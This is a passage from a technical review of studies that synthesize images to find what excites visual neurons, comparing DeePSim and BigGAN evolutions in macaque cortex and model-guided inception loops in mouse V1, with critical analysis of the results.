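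Because the generator and the distance measure both rely on fc6, a successful prediction doesn't show that fc6 captures what the neuron responds to, and Ponce and colleagues don't claim that it does. If a neuron responded to a feature that fc6 barely represents, the generator would have difficulty producing that feature, so the evolved image would lack it, and the distance measure would not account for it in the photographs. The prediction could still succeed using other features, without revealing the omission.

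The test is also coarse. For one of Ri's neurons, the photographs nearest to the evolved image showed cats, dogs and monkeys, and the farthest showed places, rectilinear textures and objects with long straight edges. Ordinary screening had already shown that the neuron responded best to monkeys, dogs and humans, so a list of categories would have predicted much the same order. To show that the evolved image adds predictive information, the experiment would have to compare it with another predictor, such as distance from the neuron's best photograph.

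Ponce and colleagues then used these photographs to study invariance, or how well a neuron's ranking of images holds when their appearance changes. They showed two monkeys three photographs and three evolved images at three positions, three sizes and four rotations. The neurons' rankings were more stable for the photographs than for the evolved images, and Ponce and colleagues suggest that neurons are less invariant when the stimulus is closer to optimal.

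A simpler possible explanation is that the three photographs differed widely in how much they excited the neuron, because they came from the near, middle and far groups, while the three evolved images all came from the final generation and probably evoked similar responses. If so, a little noise would be enough to change the order of the evolved images.

### Image complexity and gaze

Many evolved images look like a single object on a plain background, whereas random DeePSim codes give crowded textures. Rose and colleagues measured this difference with a complexity ratio. They used a cosine transform to break each image into wave patterns and counted how many of the strongest patterns it took to reach a given share of the image's total power. They averaged this count over nine shares between 50% and 99.8%, then divided it by the number of pixels. Where the table gives two values, there is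 one for each monkey.

| Images | Median complexity ratio |
|---|---|
| Gabor patches (small blurred stripes) | 0.001 |
| Gratings and line shapes | 0.010 |
| Curved solid shapes | 0.033 |
| Textures that started the evolutions | 0.033 |
| Evolved with neurons | 0.161, 0.162 |
| Searches toward a random code | 0.196, 0.204 |
| Evolved with AlexNet units | 0.209 |
| Evolved codes with their numbers shuffled | 0.224, 0.226 |
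| ImageNet photographs | 0.489 |

Rose and colleagues conclude that neurons respond most to images of intermediate complexity, comparable to an object part cut out from its background. The comparison with images from shuffled codes supports this best, because the same generator produced both sets from codes of equal length. The comparison with photographs is less informative, because even the images from shuffled codes are less than half as complex as a typical photograph. The low complexity of the evolved images could therefore largely reflect the kind of images DeePSim produces.

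The measure also covers the whole image, much of which lay outside a V1 site's receptive field. This may be why it did not differ systematically between areas. Rose and colleagues therefore treat their values as an upper limit.

They also asked whether evolved images resemble what monkeys choose to look at. The two monkeys freely viewed 5,223 photographs for a second each, and the researchers cut out the patch around the first place each animal looked. As a control, they cut a patch from the same position in a different photograph. In fc6, the evolved images had a similarity of 0.47 to the viewed patches in one monkey and 0.46 in the other, compared with 0.44 to the control patches in both. Rose and colleagues interpret this as a link between the neurons' tuning and the animals' behaviour.

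The remaining comparisons weaken that interpretation. For patches the monkeys had not looked at, the evolved images scored 0.42 and 0.41, and the shuffled images scored 0.39 in both animals. The evolved images were therefore closer than the shuffled ones to both viewed and unviewed patches, by about the same margin. If the neurons' tuning were specifically related to gaze, the margin should have been larger for the viewed patches. A separate analysis fits the interpretation better, because a network trained to label scenes found animals more often in viewed than in unviewed patches, and more often in evolved than in shuffled images.

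### Tuning around the evolved image

To see how responses change near an evolved image, Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, mapped responses around evolved images in a generator's image space. The responses fell smoothly in a bell shape that covered a wide range of image changes. The maps differed systematically from V1 to IT, and Wang and Ponce inferred from models of these differences that neurons in higher areas respond to more feature dimensions. They propose that a visual neuron signals how close an image is to a prototype.

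Wang (2023), in *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, fitted such maps with a Kent function, which describes a bell on the surface of a sphere. For a code pointing in direction u, it is proportional to

exp{κ μ·u + β[(v·u)² − (w·u)²]}.

The response peaks in direction μ, and κ sets how sharply it falls off. The parameter β makes the bell longer along axis v than along axis w.

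In a competing account, a neuron's response keeps rising along an axis in feature space. Ponce and colleagues raise this possibility for their own images, which might lie farther along such an axis than anything the animal normally sees. The neuron would then have no true preferred image, and the evolved image would mark the point where the generator reached its limit or the session ended.

A bell-shaped map is not enough to distinguish between these accounts. If the response grows in proportion to a code's component along one axis, then among codes of equal length it varies as the cosine of the angle from that axis, which also gives a smooth hump with one peak. A Kent function with a small κ has nearly the same shape, so the evidence for a prototype depends on how much faster than a cosine the response falls. Centring the map on the result of a search also makes a peak at its centre likely.

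*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) evolved images through two generators and reported that tuning curves can look bell-shaped, ramp-like or multi-peaked, depending on the optimization.

### Do images from face neurons look like faces?

Researchers often describe an evolved image by what it resembles. Ponce and colleagues call one "not inconsistent with a mammalian body" and note that the face in another is easiest to see with the right half of the picture covered. The headline of the Kempner Institute's news article on the 2026 study, *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, goes further by describing neurons as if they had desires.

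Some features of these images come from the generator. Several of Ponce and colleagues' images, including two of the three from Ri-10, contain the same distinctive patch to the right of centre. The researchers recognized it as a fault in DeePSim because it also appeared in simulated evolutions. Other features from the generator may be harder to spot.

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, tested whether people who knew nothing about the neurons would see faces in the images from face neurons. These are cells that respond more to faces than to other objects. To select them, the researchers compared each cell's average response to faces, F, with its response to other objects, N, after subtracting the background rate:

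face selectivity index = (F − N) / (F + N).

Face neurons had to score above 0.5 and lie in central IT, which excluded a more posterior region where cells often respond to a single eye. Non-face neurons scored below zero. The main analysis used 39 images from face neurons and 47 from non-face neurons.

The researchers also checked whether DeePSim could generate a recognizable face. They used gradient descent to find codes that reproduced photographs of faces as closely as possible, and included the resulting "stylized" faces as a control. Online participants then judged the images in six experiments, three of which appear in the table.

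| Image type | Said it contained a face | Scatter of clicks on "the mouth" (entropy) | Face-likeness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face photographs | 94% | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Stylized faces | 84% | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Evolved with face neurons | 19% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Evolved with non-face neurons | 11% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 2.6 | 1.2 |

In another experiment, participants chose a label from five options. When "face" was available, they chose it 44% of the time for images from face neurons and 27% for images from non-face neurons, compared with 97% for face photographs. When asked which of two photographs was more similar to an image from a face neuron, they favoured dogs about as often as faces. When asked to describe these images in a single word, they said "monkey" 14% of the time and "face" only 4%.

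Yet the images excited face neurons about as much as real faces did, and in some cases more. One neuron fired at 64 spikes per second above background in response to its evolved images, 26 to human faces and 18 to monkey faces. Among natural images, face neurons tended to fire more to those rated more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. The evolved images broke this pattern because they had low ratings but evoked very high firing rates. Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features that usually accompany faces, and that the concept of a face describes their tuning poorly.

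Humans rated these images, but macaque neurons guided their evolution, so a monkey might see more of a face in them. Bardon and colleagues acknowledge this, and left monkey faces out of the first five experiments to avoid priming the participants. In the sixth, people gave real monkey faces ratings of at least 3, well above the 1.6 for the evolved images. Difficulty recognizing monkey faces therefore cannot explain the low ratings, unless the generator makes such faces much harder to recognize.

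It is harder to tell why the search did not end in a face. The generator has codes for stylized faces, but the researchers found them by gradient descent on a known target, whereas an evolution starts from random textures and is guided only by noisy spike counts. The search may stop at partial features because they already excite the neuron strongly, or because a complete face is difficult to reach. In either case, the evolved image may not be the one that excites the neuron most, but the main argument still holds because one non-face image that excites the neuron as much as a face is enough to support it.

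These results also give a rough measure of how well a viewer's description of an image indicates which type of neuron it came from. In an equal mixture of images from face and non-face neurons, an image that a participant says contains a face comes from a face neuron about 63% of the time (0.19 out of 0.19 + 0.11), compared with 50% by chance. The word "monkey" is more informative, since participants used it in 14% of their descriptions of face neurons' images and 3% of those for non-face neurons, but most descriptions of the face neurons' images didn't use it. Researchers who label such images have usually first seen the photographs that the neuron responds to most strongly, which makes a resemblance easier to find.

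Even a correct label can mislead about what drives the cell. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone found in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* that category-selective neurons are also sensitive to learned relationships between objects. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) took a more direct approach, swapping parts such as the eyes and mouth between images of faces. In most of the neurons recorded, one facial feature accounted for most of the variation in the response, and interactions between the parts explained very little. A few dark spots in the right place could be enough to drive such a cell, even if people don't see a face in them.

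## Searching two generators with the same neuron

An evolved image reflects both the neuron whose firing guided the search and the generator that produced the image. Repeating the search with a generator that has a different prior is one way to separate these influences. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce evolved images for the same driver unit in the same session with each of two generators, DeePSim and BigGAN. Features that appear in both images probably reflect the neuron's tuning, while features that appear in only one may come from the generator.

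BigGAN, trained on ImageNet, generates photorealistic images, usually with one object in the centre. Half of the 256 numbers in its code set the object's class, and the other half set details such as pose and size. The search can also move between classes.

### Two searches in one session

Wang and Ponce recorded from two macaques with electrode arrays near the border of V1 and V2, in V4 and in posterior IT. In each session they chose one unit to drive two evolutions, each with its own generator and CMA-ES optimizer. Each evolution started from 30 images. The monkey saw interleaved images from both evolutions, each shown for 100 milliseconds with a 150-millisecond gap. Each image's score was the unit's mean firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. Because the two searches ran at the same time, a drift in the electrode signal or the animal's alertness would affect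 both. They collected 170 pairs of evolutions and kept 154, excluding short or unstable sessions.

BigGAN's images are more realistic than DeePSim's as measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images using features from a trained image classifier. A lower score means the statistics are closer. Against ImageNet, BigGAN scored about 10, DeePSim about 197 and white noise about 416. BigGAN's score rose to about 44 when random class vectors replaced the learned ones. The score of 44 may be more relevant to evolved images, since the search does not have to stay near a real class.

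DeePSim is less realistic than BigGAN but more flexible. Wang and Ponce used gradient descent to find the code in each generator that best reproduced each of 101 photographs. The median pixel correlation between photograph and reconstruction was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN often matched the overall colour but placed a single humanlike figure in the middle, whatever the photograph showed. The test favours DeePSim, which was trained to reconstruct photographs, but it also shows that BigGAN cannot easily draw an image without an object. A feature may therefore be missing from a BigGAN image because the generator could not draw it there.

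### What "alignment" means

Wang and Ponce use "alignment" for how easily a neuron's firing can steer a generator. With f for the neuron's response and G for the generator, as before, the search climbs the function

h(z) = f(G(z)).

h changes with the generator, while the neuron's f stays fixed. In one code space h may be a single broad hill that is easy to climb, and in another it may be so rugged that a search gets stuck. A generator is well aligned with a neuron when h is smooth.

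They illustrated this by simulating searches on a bell-shaped function with a maximum of 1. They distorted the function's input with an invertible network, adding more layers each time. Because the network was invertible, some code always produced the maximum, but both gradient-based and evolutionary searches ended at lower values as the distortion grew. A poor search result can therefore mean either that the generator cannot produce the right image or that the code for it is hard to find, and an experiment on a neuron usually cannot show which is true.

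Wang and Ponce measured alignment by how often the search succeeded, how strongly the neuron responded at the start and end, and how quickly the response rose. A search succeeded if the firing rate in two consecutive generations of images was significantly higher than in the first two (P < 0.01).

### Results in V1, V4 and posterior IT

The table gives the final response as a fraction of the highest block average that the site reached with either generator. Its averages cover only the pairs in which both searches succeeded by a looser criterion (P < 0.05). There were 24 such pairs in V4, 61 in posterior IT and only two in V1.

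| Area | Paired runs | DeePSim successes | BigGAN successes | Final response, DeePSim | Final response, BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 | 0.898 | 0.784 |
| Posterior IT | 106 | 67 | 65 | 0.821 | 0.820 |

DeePSim's advantage was large in V1, smaller in V4 and absent in posterior IT. In V1, DeePSim succeeded in all ten runs and the other generator in none. With so few runs, the other generator's true success rate could be as high as about 30%, but the difference is still too large to attribute to chance.

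The success criterion is fairly generous because the best two blocks can come from anywhere in a run of 15 to 60, so a noisy site has many chances to produce two high ones. The pattern across areas also held when Wang and Ponce used other criteria, including one that compared the first two blocks with the last two.

Whether a search counts as a success also depends on where it begins. BigGAN's first images excited sites in all three areas more than DeePSim's did, which left BigGAN less room to improve. But DeePSim also finished with higher firing rates in V1 and V4, so the difference in starting points does not explain the results there. BigGAN's early lead is not good evidence that neurons respond to objects, because it appeared even in V1 and could come from contrast or another simple property of photographs.

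In posterior IT, BigGAN kept its lead for longer, and the two searches then reached nearly the same average response. This average may combine sites that respond more to one generator's images with sites that respond more to the other's. BigGAN images evoked a significantly higher response in more than 40% of posterior IT sessions throughout the run. The final response was slightly higher for BigGAN in monkey A (P = 0.025), but the difference was not significant in monkey B.

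To measure speed, Wang and Ponce counted the blocks a search took to reach 80% of its maximum increase. DeePSim searches took 10.1 blocks on average in V1, 14.3 in V4 and 22.1 in posterior IT. In the 52 posterior IT pairs with a usable comparison, BigGAN took 17.7 blocks and DeePSim 22.3.

Wang concluded in her 2023 dissertation that the tuning peaks of posterior IT neurons lie closer to BigGAN's images. The 2026 results support this as a comparison between areas, because BigGAN does better in posterior IT than in V1 or V4. Within posterior IT, they show BigGAN doing better than DeePSim only in speed.

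### Differences between the generators

DeePSim and BigGAN differ in architecture and training objective as well as in whether they draw objects. Their images also differ in low-level properties, including luminance, contrast, colour and sharpness. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they did not isolate which differences matter, so these results are not clear evidence of a shift from texture to objects along the ventral stream.

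The searches also differed. BigGAN's code has far fewer dimensions than DeePSim's, so a search with BigGAN may converge faster for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Wang and Ponce tested starting step sizes on network units separately for each generator and chose 3.0 for DeePSim and 0.06 to 0.12 for BigGAN. With DeePSim, they also sometimes restricted CMA-ES to the 500 most important dimensions.

They argue that these differences cannot explain the main result. If DeePSim were easier to steer, it should have done better in every area, but its advantage disappeared in posterior IT. This rules out a constant advantage for one generator, but not a technical difference that matters more in some areas than in others. For example, DeePSim can produce a wide range of local patterns within a small V1 receptive field, whereas BigGAN may have to change a whole object to alter one edge. BigGAN could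 then fail in V1 because its code gives poor control over small patches, even if V1 cells respond well to the edges of objects.

A cleaner experiment would change one property at a time, as Wang and Ponce propose. For example, it could compare two generators with the same architecture and code length, one trained on objects and the other on textures.

There were also fewer independent sites than sessions. The 154 sessions came from 87 electrode locations, one of which Wang and Ponce sampled nine times. Most recordings were multi-unit, meaning they combined spikes from several nearby neurons. If these neurons respond to different things, each generator may find an image for a different neuron.

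### Network units responded more to DeePSim images

Wang and Ponce repeated the paired searches on units from convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, with ten evolutions per unit in each generator. DeePSim images produced higher activations in every layer, even the final one, whose units detect the ImageNet categories that BigGAN was trained to generate. In 97,730 further searches by gradient ascent on two versions of ResNet-50, the median activation was 5.22 with DeePSim and 1.115 with BigGAN. The gap was smaller in deeper layers, but DeePSim activations were still higher there.

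Wang and Ponce see this as a difference between current networks and the brain, because posterior IT responded about equally to both kinds of image. They connect the difference to the networks' reliance on texture.

DeePSim may also have an advantage with these units because its codes come from a convolutional network, as Xiao and Kreiman had suggested. They proposed using BigGAN to test whether the search works as well when the codes don't come from such a network. The network results fit their suggestion, although BigGAN's narrower range of images could also explain them.

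The posterior IT searches may also have ended too early for DeePSim to pull ahead. In the networks, BigGAN often led at first, and DeePSim took longer to overtake it in deeper layers. The monkey sessions lasted at most 60 blocks, whereas Ponce and colleagues' 2019 experiments in IT ran for up to 250 generations. The monkey scores also contained neural noise, which network units lack unless the experimenter adds it. Wang and Ponce stopped a session when responses levelled off, but a noisy search can level off below the highest response available. Researchers could test this explanation by running the network searches with neuron-like noise and the same number of images as the monkey sessions, then checking whether DeePSim still has its advantage in the deep layers.

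A separate analysis also suggests that deep network units have something in common with posterior IT. Wang and Ponce used linear models to predict the activations of 21,096 units in CaffeNet from the generators' codes. Predictions from BigGAN's class numbers improved for deeper units, while those from DeePSim's codes showed no clear trend with depth. Even so, searches with DeePSim still find the images that excite the networks' units most.

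### When the responses occur

The search used the average firing rate over 150 milliseconds. To find differences in timing within that window, Wang and Ponce compared responses to the two generators' images in 10-millisecond bins. In V4, DeePSim images evoked more firing from 50 to 110 milliseconds after the image appeared, and the two were similar after that. In posterior IT, DeePSim images evoked more firing from 50 to 90 milliseconds, but BigGAN images evoked more from about 110 milliseconds onward.

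Both kinds of image evoked the same average response in posterior IT, so an early lead for one had to come with a later lead for the other. The order is informative because the search weighted firing equally at any time between 50 and 200 milliseconds, so the scoring did not favour a late response to BigGAN images.

Wang and Ponce relate the order to earlier evidence that visual responses shift over time from coarse or local information to finer or more global information. A feedforward network gives one fixed response per image, so it has no equivalent of this change. The posterior IT neurons fired to both kinds of image throughout, and only the difference between the two responses changed sign. This effect is more modest than the one in the Kempner Institute's news article, which describes the neurons as firing to textures at first and then shifting toward objects.

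This difference may also come from something other than objects, such as contrast, which affects how quickly visual neurons respond and differs between the two generators' images. An experimenter could test whether the later response depends on objects by scrambling the BigGAN images while preserving their low-level properties, and seeing whether the late advantage disappears.

### Do the two images share a feature?

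At one posterior IT site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface. The BigGAN search began with an animal resembling an alpaca and ended with a bird-like creature on grass. The bird's neck had a curved edge similar to the one in the DeePSim image. The two sets of final images evoked similar firing rates. At another site, one generator produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and the other produced a patchwork of colours with an orange-red region in the same place.

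Wang and Ponce consider two explanations for such pairs. The site may respond to a local feature that both images contain, such as a curved edge, while the rest of each picture comes from the generator. Or it may respond to several unrelated things, and each search may have found a different one. Wang and Ponce call the second possibility superposition or polysemanticity, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) separates these terms. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties. In superposition, a population of neurons represents features along overlapping directions, and neurons can be polysemantic without it. The paired images test only whether a single site is polysemantic.

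Wang and Ponce favour the shared local feature explanation, and tested it by finding which parts of each image predicted the neuron's firing. They passed all the images from an evolution through AlexNet and divided its last convolutional layer into a 13 by 13 grid. At each grid position, they fitted a linear model that predicted the neuron's responses from the layer's features. How well the model fit at each position gave them a map, or attribution mask, of where changes in the image predicted changes in the neuron's response.

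The masks for DeePSim and BigGAN had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site, compared with 0.004 for different sites. The difference was statistically significant (P = 6 × 10⁻⁷), but a correlation of 0.13 means one mask accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

A mask also shows where the relevant changes were, not what they looked like. Two searches from one site share a receptive field, so their masks could overlap even if the images had unrelated features there. A better test compares the fitted weights, which identify the AlexNet features that predicted the response. Wang and Ponce did this too, and the median correlation was 0.034 for the same site and 0.003 for different sites. This difference was also significant, but tiny.

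They then compared the images directly, using features from a late layer of an adversarially robust ResNet-50. The average similarity was 0.414 for pairs from the same site and 0.397 for pairs from different sites, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in each group. If both groups follow bell curves, a random same-site pair is more similar than a random different-site pair only about 56% of the time. Wang and Ponce also fitted a model to each evolution and used it to synthesize images that emphasized the features it had found. This raised the similarities to 0.539 and 0.521 but left the gap about the same.

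The measures may partly explain these small differences. A feature in one corner of the picture has little effect on the similarity of the whole, and noise weakens any correlation between two fitted maps. Wang and Ponce used LPIPS to look for concentrated patches of similarity, and found an average score of 0.0017 for the same neural site and 0.0016 for different sites. For artificial units in AlexNet, which have no neural noise, the scores were 0.0017 and 0.0015, so by this measure images from the same unit were only slightly more alike than images from different units.

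When a site's two images evoked responses with similar time courses, the images themselves tended to be more similar (the correlation between time-course difference and image similarity was −0.29). The difference in average firing rate did not significantly predict image similarity. The timing result gives some further support to the idea that some pairs share a feature and others do not, but time-course differences explain less than a tenth of the variation in image similarity.

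There is also evidence for the rival explanation. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) analyzed responses to 1,379 images at 449 sites in macaque IT. They grouped the activity into clusters, each defined by a pattern across many sites. The images that most strongly activated each cluster were more alike than those that most strongly activated each site. The same was true for 159 neurons in a macaque face area. Klindt and colleagues interpret this as evidence that single neurons mix features, which become clearer when the activity of a population is combined.

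Their results are also compatible with a shared local feature. They measured similarity by colour, LPIPS over the whole image or category. A truck and a bridge might share a curve that excites the neuron and still score as very different on all three. In artificial networks, Klindt and colleagues found that clusters had more coherent images than single units even before training, so greater coherence alone does not show that a network has learned meaningful features and stored them in superposition.

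The paired evolutions support at most a weak version of the local-feature explanation. On average, images from the same site have slightly more in common than images from different sites, and in some pairs the common feature is easy to see. The data do not show that most pairs share a feature, or that the shared feature causes the response. An experimenter could test whether the curved edge drives the neuron by removing it from both the bird and the brown surface, recording again, and checking whether the response to both falls.

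Agreement between two generators is also weaker evidence when the generators share a bias. DeePSim and BigGAN both learned from ImageNet, so a feature common in its photographs could appear in both images even if the neuron's responses had little influence on it. Comparing images from different sites controls for this bias on average, because those images share it too, but it cannot confirm that a particular feature in a particular pair came from the neuron.

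### Why tuning curves can look like bells or ramps

The previous experiments did not show whether a neuron's response falls with distance from a preferred image or keeps rising along some axis. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) treats a neuron's response as a landscape over all possible images. A tuning curve is a slice through this landscape, and its shape depends on where the slice passes.

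In the 2026 study they cut such slices through BigGAN's code space, adding two more monkeys. They took the average code z* from the last generation of an evolution and moved away from it in a direction v:

r(a) = f(G(z* + a v)).

Here a is the distance moved in the code, and r(a) is the neuron's response to the resulting image. They used up to ten directions for the object's class and ten for its other details, found with the Hessian method described earlier. They adjusted a in each direction so that the images changed by comparable LPIPS distances, up to 0.4 on either side. They showed each image five to seven times.

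For small a, the curve is approximately

r(a) ≈ r(0) + s·a + ½c·a²,

where s is the slope at z* and c is the curvature. If the search ended on a peak, s is zero and c is negative, so the response falls on both sides and the curve looks like a bell. If it ended partway up a slope, s dominates and the curve looks like a ramp.

The shape of the curve also depends on the range of images tested. Suppose a neuron's response has a single peak at an image distance of 0.6 from where the search stopped. Between −0.4 and 0.4 the response only rises, so the curve is a ramp. If the search had reached the peak, the curve for the same neuron would have been bell-shaped.

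The results fit this account. Wang and Ponce ran 55 of these experiments, and 445 of the tuning curves showed a significant change in response. They compared curves measured after evolutions that raised the firing rate strongly with curves measured after evolutions that raised it less.

| | After strong evolutions | After weak evolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Curves with a significant change | 342 of 660 | 103 of 436 |
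| Bell-shaped, among these | 52% | 25% |
| Ramp-shaped, among these | 12% | 36% |
| Average image distance of the peak from the centre | 0.178 | 0.253 |

More than a third of the significant curves in each group were neither bell-shaped nor ramp-shaped, and Wang and Ponce note that some had several peaks.

This comparison is between groups of evolutions that may also differ in signal quality or in the kind of neuron recorded, so it does not directly show one neuron's curve changing from a ramp to a bell. An experimenter could test for that change by recording curves around an early and a late image from the same successful evolution.

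The bell-shaped response curves also don't establish whether neurons have preferred images, because a peak could again mark the generator's limit. If a code already produces a feature as strongly as BigGAN can draw it, moving away from that code in either direction would weaken the feature and lower the response, which would also produce a bell-shaped curve.

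## Inception loops in mouse visual cortex

A direct search optimizes images for one driver unit at a time, but an encoding model lets researchers optimize images for hundreds of neurons at once. Walker, Sinz, Tolias and colleagues (2019) did this for mouse V1 in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They called their model-guided loop an inception loop, after the film *Inception*, and needed only one night between recording sessions to fit the model and synthesize the most exciting inputs (MEIs).

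### Recording from the same neurons on different days

The five mice carried a gene that makes excitatory neurons fluoresce when they are active. Each mouse could run on a treadmill with its head fixed while a two-photon microscope scanned ten planes of cortex, 5 micrometres apart, about eight times a second. The planes lay in layer 2/3, roughly 200 micrometres below the surface, and contained over 2,000 excitatory neurons per mouse.

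On the first day, the mouse saw 5,000 grayscale ImageNet photographs once each and another 100 photographs ten times each. Each photograph stayed on the screen for 500 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 300 to 500 milliseconds, so the 6,000 presentations took about 90 minutes. A neuron's response was its total activity in the half-second that began 50 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. The 100 repeated photographs served to test the model and measure how consistently each neuron responded.

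The test on later days requires finding the same cells again. Walker and colleagues made a detailed three-dimensional image of the tissue and matched cells by their position in it. They showed the same set of photographs on different days, and the matched cells responded similarly each time.

### The encoding model

The model is a convolutional network with four parts. Its core has three convolutional layers that turn a photograph into a set of feature maps. All the neurons recorded in one mouse share this core, so thousands of cells contribute to learning the features, and each cell needs only a small set of weights of its own. These weights form the readout, which predicts the response of neuron i from the features at a single location:

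oᵢ = f(wᵢ · v(xᵢ, yᵢ) + bᵢ).

Here v(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the list of feature values at the centre of the neuron's receptive field, wᵢ holds the neuron's weights, bᵢ is a constant, and f keeps the prediction positive. The full version sums these terms over several spatial scales.

The two remaining parts correct for the animal's behaviour. The "shifter" uses pupil position to estimate how far the receptive fields have moved across the screen, because mice, unlike macaques, can't practically be trained to hold their gaze on a spot. The "modulator" uses running speed and pupil size to estimate each neuron's gain, a factor that multiplies its predicted response.

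Walker and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with the consistency of the neurons, which they measured by how well the average response to nine presentations of a photograph predicts the response to the tenth. The model reached 77.8% of this benchmark. It also outperformed a linear-nonlinear (LN) model, which they built by removing all the nonlinearities from the core. An LN model applies one linear filter to the image and passes the result through a fixed curve. It is a standard description of V1 cells and was the main comparison in the experiment.

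### How the ascent was regularized

The search started from random noise and climbed the gradient of the model's predicted response with respect to the pixels. No generator was involved, so something else had to prevent the noisy images that pixel searches usually produce. Walker and colleagues used three measures during the ascent:

- They trained four copies of the network from different random weights and averaged their gradients. High-frequency noise differs between copies, so averaging cancels part of it.
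- They filtered the averaged gradient to weaken its high spatial frequencies. The filter multiplies each frequency component by a number proportional to (ωx² + ωy²)^(−α), where ωx and ωy are the horizontal and vertical frequencies. They chose α = 0.1 by inspecting the resulting images.
- They blurred the image with a Gaussian filter after every step, and gradually reduced the width of the blur.

One step of the search is therefore

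x(t+1) = Bₜ[x(t) + ε · P(g)],

where g is the average gradient, P is the frequency filter, ε is the step size and Bₜ is the blur at step t. With α = 0.1, the filter is mild. It reduces a component with ten times the frequency of another to about 63% of its former relative strength. The blur is strongest early on, when the noise in the starting image has the most influence, and it fades so that fine detail can develop later.

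Contrast needed a separate limit. In 2019, the researchers applied it after the ascent had finished, by adjusting every image to the same mean brightness and root-mean-square (RMS) contrast, the standard deviation of its pixel values. This makes the comparison between images fair, but the pattern that most excites a nonlinear model at high contrast may not be the best one after the contrast is reduced. The same group later avoided this problem by resetting the contrast after every step.

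These rules serve the same purpose as the generator prior in the macaque experiments, but they only favour smooth images. They contain no information about objects, so they cannot turn a neuron's partial preference into a bird or a face. They are also a weak constraint, because a smooth image can still be unlike any photograph. In Xiao and Kreiman's tests, a pixel search failed for most units in deep layers. Pixel search suits mouse V1 partly because there are few values to optimise. The model works on images of 64 by 36 pixels, or 2,304 values, which is fewer than the 4,096 in a DeePSim code.

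ImageNet still influences the result, because the encoding model learned from responses to ImageNet photographs and may be less reliable for images unlike them.

### MEIs compared with other images

Textbooks describe V1 cells as detectors of oriented edges, which would respond best to something close to a Gabor patch. Many of the MEIs looked quite different, with sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular dots. The regularization is unlikely to have produced this detail, since it suppresses high frequencies. The same ascent on the LN model produced images of each neuron's linear receptive field, which lacked such detail and in some cases looked much like Gabor patches.

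The researchers showed each mouse 150 MEIs and 150 linear receptive fields, 20 times each. In the fifth mouse only, they also compared the MEIs with three other kinds of image. The first was the Gabor patch with the highest predicted response, found by grid search. The second was the best patch from 5,000 new photographs, after each was cropped to the area of the MEI and matched to its contrast. The third was the uncropped photograph that contained the best patch. The table counts the neurons that responded more to their MEI, and the neurons with a statistically significant difference in either direction.

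| Compared with the MEI | Neurons | MEI evoked more | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best cropped photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

Across the population, the MEI drove stronger responses than every stimulus it was compared with. Ten neurons responded significantly more to the linear receptive field than to the MEI, which is no more than chance would produce. If 750 neurons had no preference, a test at the 5% level would give about 19 false results in each direction.

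The photographs did better, beating the MEI significantly for 11 of 150 neurons. By the same reasoning, chance would account for about four such losses. For a few neurons, then, a photograph that the model ranked lower probably excited the neuron more than the MEI did. The photographs were also a small sample. In the model, an average of only 0.04% of them, or two in 5,000, evoked more than three quarters of the response to the MEI, so a larger collection would probably have contained stronger competitors.

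The search selected the uncropped photographs for the patch at their centre, which makes them a weaker test than they appear. A photograph whose centre excited the neuron less but whose surround was more favourable might have produced a stronger response.

Still, the best cropped photographs often looked strikingly like the MEIs, which is evidence against the idea that the corners and checkerboards are oddities of the model. Neurons also generally responded most to their own MEI, and across all 150 MEIs the correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.68.

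To test whether a neuron matches images against its MEI as a template, Walker and colleagues used each MEI as a linear filter to predict responses to the 100 test photographs. The MEI predicted them less accurately than the linear receptive field did, so it is not such a template. It excites the neuron more than the linear receptive field does because it exploits nonlinear behaviour that a single filter cannot describe. Predicting the response to an ordinary photograph requires knowing how the neuron responds to images other than the one that excites it most.

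### How the neurons were chosen

The researchers selected the 750 V1 neurons by response consistency and model performance, not at random. Each neuron had to be in the more consistent half of the population and in the top 30% for prediction accuracy under both the convolutional model and the LN model. Between 206 and 346 neurons per mouse met these criteria and some spacing rules. From those, the researchers chose the 150 in each mouse for which the convolutional model had the largest advantage over the LN model.

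This choice makes sense for a test of the method, because neurons that respond inconsistently or that the model predicts badly would reveal little about the search. It also favours the MEI, because the last step selects the qualifying neurons that a linear filter describes worst, where the MEI had the best chance of beating the linear receptive field. In this group, from one mouse, 87% of neurons responded more strongly to their MEI than to a Gabor patch, a figure that may be too high for V1 as a whole.

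The rules also excluded complex cells. Hubel and Wiesel distinguished these cells, which respond to a striped pattern wherever its light and dark bars fall, from simple cells, which respond only when the bars fall in the right places. An ideal complex cell responds equally to a pattern and its negative, so a linear filter cannot predict its response. Requiring a good LN prediction therefore removed the cells most likely to have several equally good images.

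### Does one image describe a cell?

Walker and colleagues ran the ascent for the same neuron from different random starts and got nearly the same MEI each time. They concluded that the selected cells had few obvious invariances, meaning ways to change the image without lowering the response. If a cell had responded equally to many images, different starts should have produced different MEIs.

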